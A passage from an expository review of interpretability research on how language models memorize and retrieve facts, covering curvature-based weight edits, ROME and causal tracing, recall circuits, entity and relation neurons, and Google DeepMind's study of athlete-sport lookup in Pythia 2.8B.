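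Nanda and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the amount of data. With modulus 401, where a table of the training answers would take about 417,000 bits, their networks learned the rule immediately. With modulus 53, where the table would take about 4,800 bits, networks with the usual weight decay did not learn the rule, but networks with five times as much did. Nanda and colleagues suggested that when the table is small, networks need stronger weight decay to learn the rule. In Varma and colleagues' theory, stronger weight decay changes how soon a network switches to the rule but not which circuit it ends up using, so the networks with the usual weight decay may have needed only longer training.

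Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their theory is that other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent alone has a similar but weaker effect. They also don't expect such a sharp switch in a language model, which contains many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency.

Facts about the world are a harder case. Weight decay can lead a network to replace memorized sums with a general circuit that gives the same answers using smaller weights. No general circuit can work out that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, so a network that needs this fact has to keep storing it. Language models therefore probably keep memorized facts alongside general computation throughout training.

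Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found no early phase of memorization that later gave way to rules. They studied 128 passages in Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved copies from many stages of training. By step 10,000, well before the halfway point, the one-billion-weight model's top guess was right for more than 80% of the tokens in passages that the finished model could recite. Its score on a test of basic grammar first plateaued at about the same step. Training on other text kept overwriting the passages that occurred more than five times in the data, so the model needed the repetition to retain them. Passages that occurred five times or fewer were mostly not overwritten, because learning them had changed the weights in directions that other text hardly affected.

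### Curvature for one example and for many

If memorized passages have their own directions in the weights, it may be possible to find those directions without knowing the passages. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to do this by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, a small step of size ε in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hε².

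Earlier work had linked memorized examples to high curvature in the loss. If the network has stored an exact answer, a small change to the weights can destroy it and sharply raise the loss on that example. Merullo and colleagues pointed out that averaging the curvature over many examples reverses the relationship.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with a private direction in the weights that matters only to that example, and one shared direction that matters to all of them. A private direction has a curvature of 100 for its own example and zero for the other 999, so its average curvature is 0.1. The shared direction has a curvature of 2 for every example, so its average is also 2. Averaged over the data, the shared direction is twenty times as sharp as a private one, although for any single example, its own private direction is fifty times as sharp as the shared one.

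A full table of curvatures would need an entry for every pair of weights, which is infeasible for a language model. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix W at a time. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the vectors a entering W and the gradients g at its output, which show how changes to the output would affect the loss. The averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ each give a set of perpendicular directions and a strength for each.

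Pairing an input direction v with an output direction u gives one component of W. W contains this component in the amount uᵀWv, and the component's curvature is approximately the product of the two directions' strengths. The components add up to W exactly. To edit the model, Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones until they made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three matrices in each of MLP layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with open training data.

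### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens of a memorized passage and checking whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested the model on famous quotations, which they had not used in choosing the edit, and on a range of standard benchmarks.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9% | 3.4% |
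| Completing historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Factual questions from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
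| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The results for facts fit the averaging argument. The model lost much more accuracy when it had to answer trivia questions from memory than when it had a source text to read. Accuracy barely changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the chief executives of companies. Many passages draw on a common fact, so the weights behind it should have higher average curvature.

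The edit damaged arithmetic more than it damaged trivia. This was unexpected because addition has a general rule, and in Nanda and colleagues' network the rule survived while the stored answers disappeared. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word and then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares the model to people who rely on memorized multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues also left open the possibility that the model computes sums with precise mechanisms it uses for few other tasks, in which case the deleted components would contain part of an algorithm. Measuring curvature can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows how widely the model uses a component, and a narrow algorithm and a stored table can both have low curvature.

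The gains in reasoning are weaker evidence than the losses. Accuracy on logical deduction rose with three objects, stayed the same with five and fell slightly with seven. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the improvement on Boolean expressions with "False or not (True) and False", which the original model evaluated as True and the edited model correctly evaluated as False. But the edited model reached the right answer because its errors cancelled out. It grouped the terms wrongly and also took "False or not (True)" to be true.

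The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text that it had not memorized. Its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits, rose from 19.04 to 22.84, so the loss rose from 4.25 to 4.51 bits per token. An explanation of the model's low loss can't leave out the deleted components as mere storage for recited passages, because they also lowered the loss on new text by about a quarter of a bit per token.

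The separation was cleaner in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, and the network memorized most of them. After an edit of the same kind, the share of these images given their random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network already had a general way to classify the mislabelled images, but the stored labels had been overriding it. A language model that loses a stored fact usually has no general computation that can produce the answer instead.

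### Is the separation a property of the weights?

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test on smaller networks, where they could compute the curvature of each layer exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so sharpest directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, while the network got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together as the researchers added directions, so no cut-off separated them. Merullo and colleagues got their best results in an image classifier of a different design by editing both the first and the last MLP layers, so where the separation occurs may depend on the architecture.

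The result also depended on the data used to measure curvature. For a second classifier, Bernstein and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the photographs. When they measured curvature on only the correctly labelled photographs, the sharp directions mostly served the true classification task. When they included the mislabelled ones, the separation weakened in some layers and broke down for the network as a whole. A clean separation therefore required knowing beforehand which examples the network had been forced to memorize. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature without this knowledge, but they used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

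Bernstein and colleagues studied a small transformer that had to work out a linear formula from examples in its input. With more training, it began to memorize the formulas in the training set and did worse on new ones. Deleting the flat directions of an MLP layer closed about half the gap to the network's best earlier performance on new formulas, while the same edit to an attention layer only hurt performance. This supports the idea that MLP layers hold much of what a transformer memorizes, though this network memorized formulas rather than facts.

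A model can also recite a passage it has not stored. One of Merullo and colleagues' memorized passages is a list of numbers that goes up in tens. After the edit, the model still got the next six entries right before it wrote 019 in place of 018. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, argue that a large share of the passages that count as memorized are guesses of this kind, which a model can make from general language ability. They trained image classifiers on Pythia's attention patterns to distinguish guessed passages, recalled passages and passages the model could not reproduce. The classifiers reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) of at least 89% for each class.

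The model relied on attention in the lower layers for guessed passages, and on links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers for recalled ones. Dentan and colleagues found no distinct attention pattern for passages that the model had supposedly memorized from a few occurrences, and they doubt that such memorization is real. Eichin and colleagues found that these passages did behave differently during training, and they placed most memorization in the lower layers. Dentan's group measured attention patterns and Eichin's measured changes to the weights, so their disagreement about layers may come partly from their methods.

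A more direct approach is to disable components and measure which ability declines. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, identified the layers, attention heads and neurons of Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in recall tasks than in reasoning tasks, or the reverse. Disabling the recall components cut recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, and disabling the reasoning components cut reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random components reduced both by 2%.

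This double effect is real but small, and it was measured on only 30 prompts of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five prompts. One of Fartale and colleagues' examples of reasoning is the question of which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. A model could answer that from memory. They also conclude that reasoning happens in deeper layers, but the layers they found consistently specialized for it were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28.

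Recall itself takes computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) points out that language models have no built-in lookup operation. To recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales", a model combines the words over several layers, and at an early stage its internal state still represents Wales as a country in Europe. The paper adds a separate lookup memory to take over this work. A component that helps combine the words could serve both recall and reasoning, so we shouldn't expect every component to serve only one of them.

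Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Memorization Sinks* that natural-sounding text memorized during ordinary training becomes entangled with the model's general language ability and is hard to remove later. They changed the training so that each repeated sequence activates its own set of neurons. In a model with about a billion weights, this separated memorized text from general language ability, and the model still generalized well.

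## Editing a single fact in GPT-2 XL: what localization explains

Deleting whole directions from the weights affects many facts at once. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) worked on one fact at a time. They asked where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, retrieves a fact such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They then tested their answer by changing the fact. Localization is the search for the components or weights that a stored fact depends on.

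Meng and colleagues wrote each fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). Each prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

### Causal tracing

Their method for finding the important activations, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
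2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved activation back in its place, at one position and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored activation carried information needed to predict it. The size of the recovery is the activation's indirect effect.

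Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring late-layer activations at the end of the prompt helped a lot, as expected, because the model's answer comes from that position. The new finding was a second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 of the 18.5 percentage points lost. That token comes before "is in downtown", so the vector can't depend on what the prompt goes on to ask about the Space Needle.

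That vector is the sum of the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers. To separate the contributions of the two types of layer, Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP layers then recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers 1.6. In another test, they held the MLP outputs at this position at their corrupted values while restoring a vector from a low layer. The vector lost its effect, so that effect had depended on the MLP layers above it.

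Some facts are exceptions to the averages. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, it was "Madame", so the model may have been guessing from a French title without having stored anything about her death.

### Changing one fact with a rank-one edit

Causal tracing concerns activations, so to find out how the weights store a fact, Meng and colleagues treated W, the second matrix of an MLP layer, as a memory. Its input vector is a key, and its output vector is a value. For the Space Needle, the key would represent the building and the value would hold information about it, including its city.

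A single matrix can hold many key-value pairs. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024) gives the simplest construction, which uses perpendicular keys of length 1. Each value is multiplied by the transpose of its key, and the resulting matrices are added together. Multiplying the sum by any one key returns exactly that key's value, because all the other terms vanish. If there are more pairs than perpendicular directions, recall becomes approximate. The theory of associative memory addresses how many pairs a network can then hold.

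Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces W by

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

- **k\*** is the subject's key. Meng and colleagues ran the model on several short random texts that ended in the subject's name, and averaged the vectors entering W at the last token.
- **v\*** is the new value. They searched for a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object, such as "Paris", when the MLP layer outputs it at the subject's last token. The search also penalized changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the building stays a building.
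- **C** is the covariance of the keys. If the columns of a matrix K are all the keys already in the memory, C is KKᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of key entries tends to be active together. (Unlike an ordinary covariance, it does not subtract the averages first.)
- **Λ** is the difference between the value one wants and the value W currently returns, scaled so that Ŵk\* comes out as exactly v\*.

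The added matrix is a single column times a single row, which is what "rank-one" means.

The formula assumes that W already stores its old pairs with the smallest possible total squared error, and that the edit should keep this error as small as possible while storing the new pair exactly. If V holds the old values, the first assumption gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Minimizing the same error subject to Ŵk\* = v\* gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the edit. V cancels, so one can insert a fact without knowing any of the facts already stored.

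C reduces the edit's effect on the outputs for common keys. Suppose keys have only two entries, the first usually larger, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the new key is (1, 1), the edit moves the output for the key (1, 0) by 20% of the correction v\* − Wk\*, and the output for (0, 1) by 80%. Without C, it would move both by 50%. Averaged over the keys that occur, the squared change in output is 0.8 times the squared length of the correction with C and 1.25 times without it.

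Nobody has a list of the keys that GPT-2 XL has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from text. They ran the model on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and collected 100,000 keys from every kind of token, not only names. ROME therefore uses a statistic of the data, though it otherwise works on the weights. In terms of the four treatments of stored facts, ROME lists one fact and summarizes all the others. The summary is good enough to leave the others undisturbed, but it can't explain why the model gets them right, because C leaves out the values.

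### Results on false facts

Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, to test ROME. One statement places Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the true one. It should also work when the prompt is paraphrased and leave similar subjects unchanged, so that the model still places other Ankara institutions in Ankara. The table gives the success rates for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements, with fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) for comparison.

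| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Some edits had effects that nobody had specified. After Meng and colleagues edited the model to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it wrote that the island's surroundings "include the stunning Loch Lomond". But the edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about which landmark Seattle is known for, which takes a second edit. ROME therefore changes something closer to an entry in a table than to a belief about a building.

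ROME worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLP layers there store the facts.

### Tracing results do not predict where an edit works

The two patterns matched when averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the patterns also match for individual facts. If a fact is stored at the layer where tracing finds it, it should be easiest to change there.

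They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers as the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of the nine layers and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

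At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer were slightly harder to change. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, for example at layers 16 to 20, but editing at layer 6 changed them too.

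ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and all the others. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset and another localization method.

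They also tried tasks where knowing a fact's location should be more useful, such as erasing the fact or strengthening it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Causal tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship appeared when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's tokens. This task closely imitates causal tracing itself and has little practical use.

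### What defenders of localization can still claim

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where one can best intervene to change it, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing did point to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

A large enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute. A fact's location in the unedited model may also be partly an accident. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, and Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 shows that the layer can hold the fact, but isn't evidence that it did before the edit. This weakens the confirmation that Meng and colleagues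 drew from their edits but doesn't affect the tracing results.

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit, usually by averaging over many facts and selecting a range of layers. *Moir* (2026) selects six adjacent layers in each of six models this way, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B. For a single fact, the result can depend on the wording of the prompt, which presumably doesn't change where the fact is stored. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the strongest trace for the Eiffel Tower's location was at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three sentences the model had to complete.

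### Three steps of recall

If the model retrieves information about the Space Needle before it knows the question, something must later select the city. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this selection in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, over several layers at a time, and watched the probability of the answer. With the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the account they arrived at goes as follows:

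1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the last token of "Beats Music" with many things associated with the company.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention from the last position to the subject extracts the one attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

To study the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector into scores for the whole vocabulary, as if it were the model's final output, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Turning off early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. The measure captures association more than knowledge, since the tokens for Sukarno,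 Indonesia's first president, included "Bangkok" and "Thailand" as well as "Jakarta".

The evidence for the other two steps comes from the order of the layers in which blocking attention mattered. Blocking attention to the words of the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. The effect was strongest in earlier layers for the relation than for the subject. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token. In the subject's vector, that answer had an average rank of about 1,000, so attention does more than copy whatever is most prominent there.

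Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, also seem to store some of the facts. In about 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone link the subject to the answer. A fact about Beats Music may therefore depend on both early MLP layers and later attention heads, so it may have no single location.

This account fits some models better than others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early and late sites in all four models it tested, including ones that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next word. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 XL and Llama models depend on early MLP layers for recall, but small Qwen models depend on early attention layers. In *Too Late to Recall* (2025), the early site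 was active when a language model received the subject as text, but disappeared when models built on top of that language model received the subject as a picture.

### Neurons for relations

More recent studies have looked for individual neurons, each of which is one entry of the longer vector inside an MLP layer or a similar unit. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. For each of 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation, they ranked the neurons of two Llama-2 models by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. They kept the top 3,000 for each relation, about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers.

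Setting these neurons to zero made the models worse at the relation, even for subjects that weren't used to choose the neurons, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. So facts of the same relation depend partly on the same neurons, which a list of separate facts doesn't show.

Relations differ, though, in how much they depend on their shared neurons. For constellations, disabling 50 neurons in the smaller model cut accuracy from 80% to 50%, but for people's occupations, about 20% of the answers stayed correct even with 50,000 disabled. The model failed some questions when 3,000 neurons were disabled but not when only the top 1,000 were. Liu and colleagues took 103 such questions and disabled only the other 2,000 neurons, and the model failed just 25 of them. Most of these answers therefore depended on the whole group and not on a few crucial neurons in it. Disabling the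 neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another, and the pattern of these side effects differed between the models with 7 and 13 billion weights, although both had the same training data.

### Neurons for people and places

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for neurons that respond to one subject whatever the relation is. They gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and scored each neuron by how strongly and consistently it was active at the end of the name. They treated the top-scoring neuron as the candidate "entity cell". They did this for 200 popular people, places, films and other entities, and 99% of the candidates were in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

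The search always ranks some neuron first, so its result alone is weak evidence. Yona and colleagues tested the candidates by intervening on them. When they multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect.

In the opposite test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of all entities, and then activated the original entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among its five most probable tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated no cell or another entity's cell. The 63.3% is somewhat optimistic because they tried nine strengths of activation for each entity and kept the best.

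The top candidate neuron also stayed the same across most misspellings of "Barack Obama", between "FBI" and its full form, and across several scripts for "Paris", so it responds to more than a particular string of letters. But a neuron does not always pick out exactly one thing. In Yona and colleagues' list, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same neuron, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy.

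Single-neuron control was much rarer outside the Qwen2.5 models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 cells each passed the suppression test, but only 5 of the 40 could restore facts when activated. In OLMo-7B, 23 of 37 could. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about a third of the entities had no reliable cell, though coverage was better for popular ones. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to facts stored elsewhere in the network. Activating Obama's cell identifies him as the subject for the later layers, which still have to produce his wife's name. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already tried to work out that kind of lookup neuron by neuron.

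### Why "Seattle", and how many bits it saves

These methods show where a model retrieves a fact and which weights one can change to alter it, but they do not explain why the model stores that fact rather than another. For example, before a ROME edit, the name "Space Needle" produces a key, the MLP layers turn the key into a value, and attention brings "Seattle" to the end of the prompt. After the edit, the same steps at the same position and in the same layers produce "Paris", which is wrong.

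The difference is in the value. Meng and colleagues replaced "Seattle", which the model learned from its training text, with "Paris". As with the stored random answers, an explanation that describes the mechanism must still list the fact.

Localization also does not show how much knowing facts lowers the model's loss. If knowing a fact raises the probability of the right token from 8.5% to 27%, the averages in Meng and colleagues' corrupted and clean runs, it lowers the loss on that token by about 1.7 bits. If that token comes up once in a million tokens, the average loss falls by less than two millionths of a bit. Adding up the reductions from all stored facts would require knowing what the facts are and how often each one helps predict text. The 1,000 traced prompts can't provide this information, because Meng and colleagues chose facts that the model already knew and cut each text off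 just before the answer. The frequencies have to be counted in text. To estimate how often certain facts appeared in Llama-2's training data, which is not public, Liu and colleagues had to count documents in a different, public collection.

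## Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B: whether a lookup table can be taken apart

In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how a language model looks up one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They expected the model to store these facts in superposition, meaning it represents more things than it has neurons, so each fact involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many facts.

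### Reducing the model to five MLP layers

The Google DeepMind team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task well for many athletes. Each prompt gave one example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then an unfinished line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team began with several thousand baseball, basketball and American football players from Wikidata and kept the roughly 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

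Some lucky guesses pass this filter. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes whose sports it hadn't memorized, it would be right for about 333 of them. The team chose the 50% threshold to exclude most of these guesses.

The model's computation has three stages, much like those that Geva and colleagues described:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the tokens of the name at its last token.
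2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the gathered name into a vector that contains the sport in a simple form, so that a linear formula can read it off.
3. Attention heads in later layers, above all head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

To check this account, the team deleted or simplified one part of the model after another and counted how often it still output the right sport.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
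|---|---|
| Complete | 100% |
| A linear formula replaces everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| The same formula, applied after layer 6 | About 90% |
| Also without the text before the name, and without attention from layer 2 on | 85% |
| Also without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

The first figure is 100% only because of the filter. The linear formula comes from the weights of head 20 and the output weights for the three sports. The team did not fit it to the athletes, so the formula itself can't have memorized their sports.

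For names of exactly two tokens, the team could simplify further by replacing the first stage with a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. The remaining stack of five MLP layers takes this sum and returns a sport. According to Google DeepMind's third post, the sport is correct for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

### The size of the table

Naming one of three sports takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so given the list of names, the sports of 1,500 athletes take at most about 2,400 bits. The total is lower if some sports are more common than others. For example, if half the athletes played baseball and a quarter played each of the other two sports, the average would be 1.5 bits per athlete and the total 2,250 bits.

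The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, each with 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights, for a total of about 256 million weights. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the whole table would fit into about 660 weights, but the same layers also process every other text the model reads. Nanda and colleagues guessed that Pythia 2.8B knows more than 50,000 facts, and they considered it a weakness of their study that 1,500 facts are too few to determine how so many neurons work.

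At 86% accuracy, the network's top answers also provide only a little over half of the information in the complete table, about 0.86 of 1.58 bits per athlete. This assumes that the three sports are equally common and that the errors are split evenly between the two wrong sports.

### First hypothesis: neurons that recognize whole names

The network has to respond to the combination of first and last name, rather than simply adding up separate evidence from each name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan did.

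A single neuron can detect a full name from its tokens. Let is_michael and is_jordan be 1 when the name contains that token and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes is_michael + is_jordan − 1 and sets negative results to zero outputs 1 for Michael Jordan, and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Giving every athlete their own neuron would be wasteful, so the Google DeepMind team considered a version in which athletes share neurons. Each neuron responds to several names, each name activates its own set of neurons, and those neurons output all the facts the model has stored about the person. The team called this single-step detokenization. If this hypothesis is right, the five layers work in parallel, each using the name's tokens directly.

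The team tested this in three ways, and all three results went against it.

First, they cut the connections between pairs of MLP layers by replacing what one layer passes to the other with its average. This shouldn't matter if the layers work side by side, but performance fell significantly, especially when they cut the connections leading out of layer 2. The evidence isn't conclusive, because layer 2 might only change the name vectors in some fixed way, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might have come to rely on that change.

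Second, they collected nine facts that the model knows about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his team, his shirt number and the year he entered the NBA. They replaced one neuron at a time with its average value and recorded how much this changed the probability of each answer. If the same neurons deliver every fact about Jordan, a neuron that matters for one should matter for the others. But the effects on different facts were hardly correlated. The only moderate correlation was between two years, 1984 for the NBA draft and 1992 for the Olympics. The test covers only one athlete, but the result is hard to reconcile with neurons that output all of his facts together.

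The third test asked where in the network the two names combine. For any neuron, one can compute

(activity for Michael Jordan) − (average for other Jordans) − (average for other Michaels) + (average for everyone else).

The result is 0 if the neuron only adds the contributions of the two names, and positive if it responds to the combination. For neurons with a direct effect on the sport, the team computed it before and after the activation function, the step that suppresses negative values. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the final value arose in that step. Most was already in the input, so earlier neurons must have done part of the combining. The team made many subjective choices in designing this test and warned against relying on it too heavily.

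### Second hypothesis: scramble the name, then look it up

Earlier neurons may have to prepare the name because of a limit on what one layer can do with a sum of two vectors. Before the activation function, a neuron's value for a name is one number for the first name plus one for the surname, plus a constant. It follows that

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan).

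If a neuron is active for both real basketball players, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the neuron is also active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A neuron that reads the sum directly therefore cannot be active for just the two real players.

The network could avoid this by first giving every full name a new vector, nearly perpendicular to the vectors of all other names, even those that share a token with it. A neuron in a later layer could then respond to the new vectors of all basketball players and to little else. The Google DeepMind team called this hash and lookup; a hash function turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. Even layers with random weights should scramble names fairly well, so on this account the facts are in the later layers.

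The scrambling layers contain information about sports and about which names belong to real people, although the strict form of the hypothesis implies that they contain neither. When the team trained a classifier on the vectors after each layer and tested it on other athletes, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Under strict scrambling, accuracy would have stayed at chance and then jumped. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same tokens.

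The team got one favourable result when they measured how far the layers break the equation above. Most MLP outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to breaking it completely, significantly more than in layers with random weights. But this shows only that the layers break up the sum, and they may also do much else.

The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup. In random pairs of a baseball player and a player of another sport, it is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that earlier layers have already produced. But when the team removed the directions carrying that signal from its input weights, it was still more active for the baseball player 83% of the time. The neuron also responds to "goal" in "goalkeeping"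 and to "External" in "External Links", so it isn't purely a baseball neuron.

To test whether the neuron looks up individual players, the team removed from each athlete's vector everything that a combination of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce. The neuron still ranked about 60% of pairs correctly from what was left, which is better than chance. The team later realized that this result fits either account. The neuron could be using information unique to each player, as they first thought, or, if the vectors are noisy, some of the baseball signal that all these players share could have survived the removal.

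That left a weaker hypothesis, that the early layers mostly scramble their input and the later ones mostly look up facts. The evidence is broadly consistent with it, but the team found it extremely hard to think of a result that would refute it. They stopped after six or seven person-months, and the third post concludes that they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version" of their goal.

### Why a table may have nothing inside it

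In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argued that better methods might not have helped. Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of features. A microfeature belongs to one example or a few closely related ones, such as being Michael Jordan. A macrofeature is common to many examples, such as having the first name George. The argument then runs as follows:

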